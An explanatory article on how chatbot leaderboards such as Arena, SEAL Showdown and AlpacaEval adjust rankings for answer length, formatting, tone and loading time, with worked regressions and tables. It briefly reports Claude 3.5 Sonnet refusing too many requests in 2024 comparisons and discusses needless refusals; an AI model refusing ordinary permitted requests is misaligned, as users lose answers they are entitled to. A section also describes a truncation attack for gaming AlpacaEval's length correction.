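After choosing a formula, analysts usually divide each variable by its standard deviation across votes, so that one unit is a typical difference. Arena's length coefficient in 2024 was 0.249. If the standard deviation of the length variable was 0.33 (an invented figure), an answer twice as long as its rival gained 43 rating points. This scaling is another reason coefficients from different arenas are hard to compare. If every model on a site writes at about the same length, one standard deviation is a small gap, and the coefficient will be small even if raters there care about length as much as raters elsewhere.

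*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. It reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, and presents this as evidence of less length bias and more reliable votes. That may well be true of researchers, but more uniform answers or more random voting would also lower the coefficient.

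### Arena's sentiment control

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to Arena's four attributes. They counted the emoji. For tone, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the content was good or bad news. They then repeated the regression without length and formatting.

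| Attribute | Coefficient, all attributes | Coefficient, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, and emoji make almost no difference in either regression. Since every answer has exactly one tone, only comparisons between tones are informative, and the coefficient of −0.003 for "very negative" doesn't mean that hostility has no effect. The gap between the coefficients for very positive and neutral is 0.054 with all the attributes included and 0.088 without length and formatting. More than a third of enthusiasm's apparent advantage therefore overlaps with being longer or more heavily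 formatted.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each other tone:

| Tone of the answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
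| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

A calm, factual tone loses to every other tone except mild negativity. The win rates make tone look much more important than the coefficients do, since a 64% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.56, about ten times the 0.054 gap between the coefficients. This is partly because the win rates also reflect other features of cheerful answers, such as their length and the strength of the models that wrote them. Scaling may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues don't state how they scaled the tone variables. If they standardised them, the coefficients describe less than a full change of label. Neither figure measures the effect of rewriting a neutral answer in a cheerful tone.

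With tone and emoji included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

### Attributes that may be substance

Some adjustments raise no question about substance. The side of the screen an answer appears on, for example, plainly isn't a merit of the answer. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a variable for each preference.

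Citations are much harder to classify as style or substance. Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of cited sources. They then had a language model check, in roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Voters seem to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, which suggests that citation count is a style attribute.

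Researchers seem to vote differently. On *SciArena*, voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons from the same platform, judged by 102 researchers, and found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while one standard deviation more diversity raised it by 1.8. They measured diversity with the Shannon index,

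diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the answer's citations that go to each source. Eight citations to one source score 0, eight spread evenly over four sources score 2, and eight to different sources score 3. Citing the same source again raises the count without necessarily raising diversity, whereas Miroyan and colleagues counted sources. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default, because style had different effects there from those in ordinary chat. Given this evidence, that was a sensible choice.

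Hedging has a similar ambiguity. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 96 answers about images, changing phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Average scores from three LLM judges rose by 0.17 to 0.20, from starting points between 2.1 and 2.4. Liang and colleagues regard the edits as pure style because the underlying claims stayed the same. That is fair for the openings, but "appears to be" also signals how confident the reader should be, which is useful if the model is often wrong about such things and misleading if it is nearly always right. Counting hedging phrases doesn't show which of these is the case.

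Li and colleagues suggested that words associated with refusal could also serve as a style attribute. Refusals affected early rankings. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high in 2024. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reported that in battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests.

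A needless refusal is a failure of substance, because the user gets no answer, but the ordinary length adjustment already removes part of the penalty for it. A 30-token refusal against a 600-token answer scores −0.90 on the length variable. With Arena's coefficient and the invented standard deviation above, the regression attributes about 117 rating points of the refusing model's disadvantage in that vote to its brevity. Refusals that lose also raise the length coefficient, because they are very short. Adding refusal words to the style list would remove more of the penalty, so it seems better to report refusals separately.

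Vocabulary variety may also reflect substance. An answer that names five medicines uses more distinct words than one that keeps repeating "medication". When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, as a rough way of excluding names, the increase in the odds of winning associated with variety fell from 16.8% to 13.3%. For this reason, they don't call the measure "richness". Adjusting for variety could penalise models for being specific.

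### Errors in the measurements

A program that counts tokens gives the same result every time, but tone labels are judgements, and some will be wrong. Suppose very positive and neutral answers are equally common and Gemini mislabels one in ten of each as the other. When one answer is labelled very positive and the other neutral, both labels are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18%, the two answers actually have the same tone. If the errors are unrelated to the votes, the observed win rate of 64% implies a true win rate of 67.5%.

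For an attribute on a continuous scale, let x be the true difference between two answers and let the recorded difference be x + u, where u is random noise unrelated to anything else. In a linear regression with this one attribute, the expected coefficient is approximately

true coefficient × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

In a logistic regression with modest effects, the shrinkage is about the same. Noise with the same variance as the true differences cuts the coefficient in half.

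This shrinkage leaves some of the effect of style in the ranking. Suppose model A is on average one unit more cheerful than model B, and each unit truly adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. The noise averages out over thousands of votes, so the measured gap between the models is still one unit. But if noise has halved the estimated coefficient to 0.2, the adjustment removes only about 35 rating points from A's lead instead of about 70. The other 35 stay in A's model coefficient and are mistaken for substance.

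Estimating a separate strength for each model makes noise in the tone labels a bigger problem. The strengths absorb each model's usual tone, so the regression estimates the tone coefficient only from how responses differ from that usual tone. For example, half of the true variance in tone might come from differences between models' usual tones, with the noise variance as large as the other half. Noise would then make up a third of the variance in the labels but half of the variance that the regression uses.

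Labelling errors may also follow a pattern. If Gemini tends to label long, heavily formatted answers as enthusiastic, the tone coefficient will include part of the effect of length and formatting. If it labels deserved criticism as negative despite the instructions, the coefficient will include part of the effect of substance. Such errors can make the coefficient too large as well as too small.

The usual way to check a language model's labels is to have people label a sample. Miroyan and colleagues did this for the labels they used to sort prompts by purpose. On 150 prompts, the model and people agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.812, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues report no such check for tone, so their small tone coefficients are weak evidence that tone matters little. Mislabelling could also have affected the comparison between supporting and irrelevant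 citations. If the language model marked some supporting citations as irrelevant and vice versa, the two coefficients would move closer together, and voters would look less discerning than they are.

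## Fitting a style-adjusted ranking to human votes

A single logistic regression on the votes and their measured style differences produces both the ranking and the style coefficients. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, and since July 2025 Arena has also dropped conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4% of votes.

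### The regression, worked by hand

Let X be the row of +1, −1 and zeros that represents a vote in the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Li and colleagues add a second set of columns, Z, for the style differences between the left answer and the right one. The predicted probability that the left answer wins is

p = σ(Xβ + Zγ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here β contains one model coefficient per language model, and γ contains one style coefficient per attribute. The computer chooses the β and γ that minimise the average logistic loss,

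loss = −(1/n) Σ [Y ln p + (1 − Y) ln(1 − p)]

where Y is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.105 if the left answer wins and 2.303 if it loses, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Suppose that model A meets model B 1,000 times, with these invented results:

| A's answer | Battles | A's wins | A's win rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than B's | 800 | 560 | 70% | +1 |
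| Shorter than B's | 200 | 90 | 45% | −1 |
| Either | 1,000 | 650 | 65% | |

Without the length column, A's lead is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619, or 107.5 rating points.

To adjust for length, set B's strength to zero, so that β is A's lead, and write every row with A on the left. (Swapping the sides would reverse the signs of X and z and the outcome together, and the loss would stay the same.) A's log-odds of winning are then β + γ when its answer is longer and β − γ when it is shorter. Let p₁ and p₂ be the corresponding probabilities. At the minimum, the loss has zero slope in both β and γ, which gives two equations:

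800p₁ + 200p₂ = 560 + 90

800p₁ − 200p₂ = 560 − 90

Adding them gives 1,600p₁ = 1,120, so p₁ = 0.70, and then p₂ = 0.45. The fit reproduces the observed win rates exactly, because it has two unknowns and only two groups to match. Converting to log-odds,

β + γ = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847

β − γ = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201

β is half the sum, 0.323, and γ is half the difference, 0.524. At equal length, z is 0, so A's predicted win rate is σ(0.323) = 58%, a lead of 56 points. Adjusting for length removes about half of A's lead.

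The average loss is 0.693 for a coin flip, 0.647 with A's strength alone and 0.626 with length added. Length improves the predictions, but the votes remain mostly unpredictable. A and B never wrote answers of equal length in these data, so the 58% is an interpolation. It depends on the assumption that being longer helps A exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

The raw lead doesn't split neatly into a style part and a remainder. If A had been longer in 500 battles and shorter in 500, with the same win rates of 70% and 45%, it would have won 57.5% overall, a raw lead of 52.5 points. The adjusted lead would still be 56. The lead grows even though A had no length advantage to remove, because win probability is a curved function of the lead, and averaging it over battles pulls the overall win rate towards one half. So if every gap in an adjusted table is a few percent wider than in the raw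 one, the widening isn't evidence about style.

Standardising z can also distort β. Dividing z by its standard deviation changes γ but not β. Subtracting its mean, as many standardising routines do, changes β. In the first example, the mean of z is 0.6, so subtracting it turns β into 0.323 + 0.6 × 0.524 = 0.638, or 111 points, and the "adjusted" lead becomes larger than the raw one. This problem affects an analyst who always lists the same model first, but mostly not an arena that places models on the left and right at random, because its left-minus-right differences average close to zero.

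With many models, the same kind of equations must be solved by computer. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The regression estimates a strength for each model but only a few style coefficients, which apply to every pair. Arena has also described an "online" version that updates the coefficients after each new vote. It follows changes in the votes but never settles on a final answer, whereas refitting all the votes together does if a stable answer exists.

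### Anchors, weights and ties

The fitted strengths still need an anchor, a model whose rating is fixed in advance. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the old open model Mixtral 8x7B at 1114, and Scale AI fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. If B is the anchor at 1000, A has a raw rating of 1107.5 and an adjusted rating of 1056. B's rating is the same on both lists only because the analyst fixed it there. A model's rating can therefore rise after adjustment merely because the anchor's style was more popular than the model's own, so only the gaps between ratings within one list are informative.

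To keep often-shown pairs from dominating, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote's term in the loss by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair. If A meets B 1,000 times and C 100 times, each A–C vote counts ten times as much as an A–B vote. Weighting would make little difference if the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, since every pair would imply the same strengths. It matters when C is unusually good against A in particular. In July 2025 Arena adopted a revised scheme that weights battles inversely to how often they appear, and acknowledged that it produces wider intervals and more ties in the ranking. Weighting also makes γ closer to an average over pairs of models than to an average over votes.

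Scale AI lets voters declare a tie by choosing "both good" or "both bad", and applies the half-win rule to either, setting Y to 0.5. The loss for a tie is smallest when p is one half, so ties pull both β and γ towards zero. Suppose A and B also tied 250 times, 200 of them when A's answer was longer. A's win rate becomes 66% when its answer is longer and 46% when it is shorter, which gives β = 0.252 and γ = 0.412. The adjusted lead falls from 56 points to 44. On Arena's real leaderboard, excluding ties widens the gap between first and tenth place by a similar proportion, from 29 points to 36. The leading models keep about three quarters of their votes in that version.

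Counting a tie as half a win for each side is convenient, but it treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones. A statistical model with "tie" as a separate outcome could distinguish these cases, but it would need more coefficients.

### Intervals, and votes that belong together

The uncertainty in a rating can be estimated with the *bootstrap*, which refits the regression to many random resamples of the votes and records how much the ratings vary. Scale AI uses this method, as did Arena until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. The calculation uses the variability of the individual votes and the curvature of the loss around its minimum, which indicates how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro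 a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, so the 95% interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53.

The variance of a log-odds estimated from n votes is about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), which is 1/168 for the 800 battles and 1/49.5 for the 200. Since β is half the sum of the two log-odds, its variance is a quarter of the sum of their variances, or 0.0065. The standard error is therefore 0.081, or 14 points, and the 95% interval for A's adjusted lead over B runs from 29 to 84 points. The interval for the raw lead, from the same 1,000 votes, runs from 85 to 130 points. The adjusted interval is about a fifth wider because the adjusted lead relies heavily on the 200 battles in which A was shorter.

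All of this assumes that the votes are independent, but often they aren't. After voting on Arena's present site, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session contained 118 votes. Those votes came from one person, were probably about one subject, and share some of the text. LMArena uses only the first vote of each session in its statistics on topics and languages, to keep long sessions from dominating, but it counts every vote in the leaderboard.

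*Clustering* the standard errors corrects for this without discarding votes. Suppose one user casts five votes and picks the longer answer every time, while the regression gives that answer a 60% chance in each vote. Each prediction is off by 0.4. Squaring the five errors separately and adding them gives 0.8. Clustering adds each user's errors before squaring, which gives 2² = 4. The result is five times as large because five votes from someone who always likes long answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A bootstrap does the same by resampling whole users instead of single votes.

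Correlation between a user's votes increases the variance of an average by a factor of approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's votes. If A's 1,000 votes came from 200 users with five votes each and ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 1.4, and the interval for the raw lead would widen to run from 81 to 134 points. The variance of style coefficients probably increases more, since a user who prefers longer responses tends to do so from one vote to the next.

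Arena's July 2025 description of its intervals doesn't mention clustering, so the published intervals may be too narrow, though the large share of first votes limits the effect. The effect should also be modest on Scale AI's platform, where about 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total.

Votes also cluster by prompt, since thousands of people may paste in the same riddle. In July 2025 Arena began capping the number of votes it keeps for the most repeated 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Clustering the standard errors by prompt would instead keep those votes and widen the intervals. To allow for dependence within both users and prompts, an analyst can add the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtract the variance clustered by user-prompt pair.

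### From coefficients to ranks

The last step is to sort the models by β. Since intervals overlap, LMArena publishes a *rank spread* beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In mid-November 2026 the top two models on Arena's default text table had ratings of 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5, and both had a spread of 1 to 3.

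Earlier leaderboards showed only each model's best possible rank. This favored new models, because they had few votes and therefore wide intervals with high upper bounds. Several models could also share a single rank, so the ranks from those years given below may not be unique.

### Arena's first adjusted ranking

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research organisation in which Arena began, published the first version of style control, with four attributes. It fitted the regression three times:

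| Attributes included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length is the dominant style variable. Adding formatting to the model hardly changes the coefficient for length, but adding length reduces the coefficient for lists by nearly three quarters. Most of the apparent reward for lists seems to arise because answers with lists are long.

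Five well-known models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment, which separated them in the ranking. The table also includes Claude 3 Opus, which ranked lower than these five before the adjustment.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
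| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B "rise substantially", but this overstates Llama's change, since its overall rank stayed at sixth. Llama gained mainly on the models that fell below it. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first. The falls were larger, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from fourth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth on the same prompts.

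The formatting coefficients are small, but adding formatting to a regression that already included length still moved GPT-4o-mini from eighth to eleventh. The effect on a model's rating is the coefficient multiplied by how much its formatting differs from that of its rivals. A model one standard deviation ahead on all three formatting attributes gains 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.074 in log-odds, or about 13 points. Where ratings are close together, 13 points can change a model's rank by several places.

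### Arena's later changes

The adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025, except for search. Arena has also tried adding tone to the attributes. Between April and July 2025, LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable, so the adjustment had not needed constant retuning. Besides the changes to intervals, weights and repeated prompts, Arena began in September 2025 to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

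Arena last changed the regression itself in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles that start inside an ordinary one-model chat. It added terms for position and shared developer to the text, vision, search and document rankings, and these work the same way as style attributes. The position term marks a battle as coming from a direct chat, and its coefficient accounts for the extra log-odds of the left answer. The other term marks a shared developer. Without it, a company whose models people often choose to chat with would get the advantage of a shared developer more often than its rivals.

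An earlier LMArena finding makes the shared-developer preference plausible. In the 2025 data, Gemini models won less often after the first vote of a session, when the context could come from any developer's model. The drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous winning answer. It isn't clear whether voters like consistency or models are better at continuing text from the same developer's models. If the second explanation is right, the term removes the effect of a real, though narrow, ability from the ranking.

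Votes from direct chats also shift the mix of prompts towards longer and harder requests, coding, and instruction following. The regression has no term that corrects for this shift, so β now describes a somewhat different population of battles.

Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can check how the models from 2024 now rank. The unadjusted figures below come from Arena's table of late October 2026 and the adjusted ones from its default table three weeks later.

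| Model | Unadjusted rating and rank | Adjusted rating and rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1286 (265th) | 1318 (270th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit version) | 1282 (272nd) | 1334 (249th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1281 (273rd) | 1343 (234th) |
| Grok-2-mini | 1281 (274th) | 1308 (281st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1458 (42nd) | 1445 (90th) |

The four older models had the same number of votes in both tables, so new votes on them can't explain the differences. They are within five points of one another before adjustment, but afterward Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o-mini by 25 points and Grok-2-mini by 35. The pattern of August 2024 still holds after two years of new opponents and revised methods, although the two analyses share some votes and so are not independent tests. Adjustment also cuts Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 177 points to 102, a change much larger than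 any gap among today's top ten.

### A second design: SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, which launched in September 2025 with 13 models, collects votes during real conversations. Users chat with a model they chose, and the application occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, the current model and a challenger reply to the same message with their names hidden, and the conversation continues from the answer the user prefers.

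Because the user has chosen one of the two models being compared, Scale AI's baseline regression includes a term for being the model in use, much like Arena's term for a shared developer. It also includes an intercept, which can absorb a preference for one side of the screen. Scale AI then adds raw differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

In Scale AI's data, the answer on the left won 67% of battles when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side of the screen made no difference, the other 13% of such battles would be ties, and the longer answer's advantage would be 177 rating points. But these win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any adjustment, so some of the 177 points may reflect the strength of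 the models that tend to write long answers.

Scale AI also reports how the ranking changes with each attribute on its own:

| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
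| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Length accounts for most of the adjustment's effect here, as it did at Arena. Adjusting for length alone puts each of the 13 models within two places of its rank after adjusting for all three attributes. With the adjustment, GPT-5 Chat replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place.

OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown when called through its API, and Scale AI displayed that text as it was, without asking the model for formatting. Adjusting for Markdown alone lifts o3 from ninth to fifth. This is a good use of style control because o3's plain text was partly a result of how the platform called the model, and a one-line instruction might have made it use Markdown.

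### Is loading time a style attribute?

Loading time doesn't fit the definition of a style attribute well. Length and formatting are properties of an answer's text, but the same text can load quickly at night and slowly at noon.

Loading time also combines several things, and the regression has one coefficient for all of them. A long answer takes longer to write out, a busy server slows every answer, and a reasoning model may work for a while before its first visible word. Adjusting for server delays is sensible, since a busy server is not evidence about the model, but adjusting for reasoning time risks removing differences in capability from the ranking. The time spent on length overlaps with the length attribute, which may be why the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 falls to seventh when the regression adjusts for loading time alone but is third when it adjusts for all three attributes.

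Users tended to vote for slower answers, which is another reason for caution. Scale AI acknowledges that some unmeasured factor, rather than the wait itself, may explain this. If slower models gave better answers, for example, the adjustment would penalise them for that quality.

A platform can avoid deciding whether to correct scores for speed by showing both answers together once they are complete. Voters could no longer react to the difference in speed, and a slow model would keep whatever it gained by thinking. Speed matters to anyone choosing a product, but it would be more useful to report it in a separate column, in seconds, than to correct the score for it.

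## Adjusting an automatic judge's win rates for length

Arena's regression followed an earlier one for AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model. AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions, meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The tested model answers each instruction, and the judge compares its answer with that of a fixed baseline model. In version 2.0, the judge and the baseline are both the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of the 805 probabilities is the model's win rate. According to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, a run takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10, so developers can repeat it throughout training.

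AlpacaEval's designers knew that judges favoured long answers, but they did not correct for this at first because people favoured them too. When two answers differed noticeably in length, an earlier GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and human annotators chose it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority in 62.2% of cases, not far below the 65.7% for an individual annotator. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues therefore set out to estimate what the win rate would be if each answer were as long as the baseline's.

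### The regression, term by term

Let m be the tested model, b the baseline and x an instruction. With σ as the logistic function again, the predicted probability that m wins is

p = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in a Bradley–Terry regression.

In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Each tested model has its own φ, so the correction isn't a flat penalty on long answers. A model whose longer answers win no more often than its shorter ones has a φ near zero, so the correction hardly changes its score.

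The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. If the baseline is much better at coding than at anything else, for example, most models will lose to it on coding. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms set how strongly a model's results depend on it. Dubois and colleagues include difficulty to make the estimates more precise. Including it should also keep some of the baseline's strength out of φ if the baseline tends to write more on the instructions it handles well.

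The regression has two stages. The first fits all the models jointly to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. The second holds those difficulties fixed and fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model never changes existing scores.

To get the *length-controlled win rate*, they remove the length term and average the remaining predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

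Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model term is −0.6, φ is 0.8, and the difficulty term for one instruction is 0.2. The model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Since tanh(−1) is −0.76, the length term is 0.8 × (−0.76) = −0.61. The log-odds are then −1.01, which gives the model a 27% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

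The adjusted score keeps two properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, because all three terms are zero and σ(0) is 50%. The two models' scores against each other also add up to 100%. Swapping the models changes the sign of every term, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), and σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), so if a model scores 40% against the baseline, the baseline scores 60% against that model. Dividing win rates by length would generally lose both properties. Adding terms for formatting or tone would keep them, as long as each term changes sign when the answers are swapped.

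### How well it worked

Dubois and colleagues first asked several models to be as concise as possible, or to answer with as much detail as possible, and compared the scores (in percent):

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
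| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

The adjustment cuts GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to about 10 and nearly eliminates Mixtral's. It helps the other models much less. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grows slightly, though from a higher starting point. Some variation is reasonable, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

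On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment raised that version of GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Commercial models often wrote shorter answers and mostly gained, while the largest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences, as one would expect if those models had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

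Adjusting for length raised the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not strong. LMSYS (2024) compared 20 leading models and found a correlation of only 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 for MT-Bench, an older benchmark with an LLM judge. Closely matched models are harder to rank, so the two results don't conflict, but the lower one is more relevant to anyone choosing among the best models. Arena did not adjust for style at the time, which limits what we can conclude from agreement with it.

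### The truncation attack

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut the model's answers down to a few characters, except where they beat the baseline at about the same length. The short answers nearly always lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length. It therefore predicts that the model would do very well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

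Suppose a model's answer has been cut in 700 of 800 comparisons. The model wins 2% of those and 60% of the 100 in which its answer is whole, so its raw win rate is 9%. Let the length variable be −0.9 for the cut answers and 0 for the whole ones, and ignore difficulty. The regression fits both groups exactly with φ = 4.8, and the adjusted win rate is 60%, the same as if the 700 comparisons with cut answers were left out.

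Dubois and colleagues counter this with *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the loss for large values of φ, so the model term has to account for more of the defeats. If the penalty held φ at 1 in this example, the adjusted win rate would be about 18%. When they truncated real GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, and the adjusted rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty barely changed the scores of honest entries.

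The penalty therefore weakens the attack without stopping it. This particular attack would not have been worthwhile anyway, because the GPT-4 versions near the top of the leaderboard had adjusted scores of 30.2% or more with their answers intact. The greater worry is a model that is not designed to game the score but gives a one-line non-answer when it can't answer a question, because the judge's votes on it would show the same pattern.

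A simpler correction is far more vulnerable to the attack, which added 40.8 points to its score, compared with 8.5 for the regularised regression. The simpler correction averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate where it wrote less. Each group gets half the weight however small it is, so a few intact long answers can count as much as hundreds of truncated ones.

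### Matching lengths instead of modelling them

An alternative is to compare only answers of similar length, which avoids assuming how length affects the judge. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, which takes this approach. For each AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers, one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference in the same length band.

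They split an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* includes correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, and it grows with length. To test this split, they had GPT-4 Turbo write altered answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. Illogical, biased and toxic answers lost clearly despite having about the same information mass. Concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. An answer pasted three times over had no more information than the original and won less than half the time.

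The pasted answers show that extra length alone did not make this judge prefer an answer, at least when the repetition was obvious. The experiments suggest that both parts matter, but they don't support the assumption that quality is their sum. The two parts also don't correspond to style and substance, because information mass includes material the reader wanted.

Hu and colleagues then had 25 people who work with language models judge three sets of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The third set came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. The figures are win rates in percent:

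| Answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

When lengths are matched, the judge and the people agree to within about a point. The length-controlled score estimates the result at equal length, so it is better compared with the human votes on answers of matched length. Against those votes, its errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues also conclude that length control is unreliable because the length-controlled score for concise answers differs by 24 points from the human votes against the usual baseline. That comparison is unfair, because those people saw answers of unequal length.

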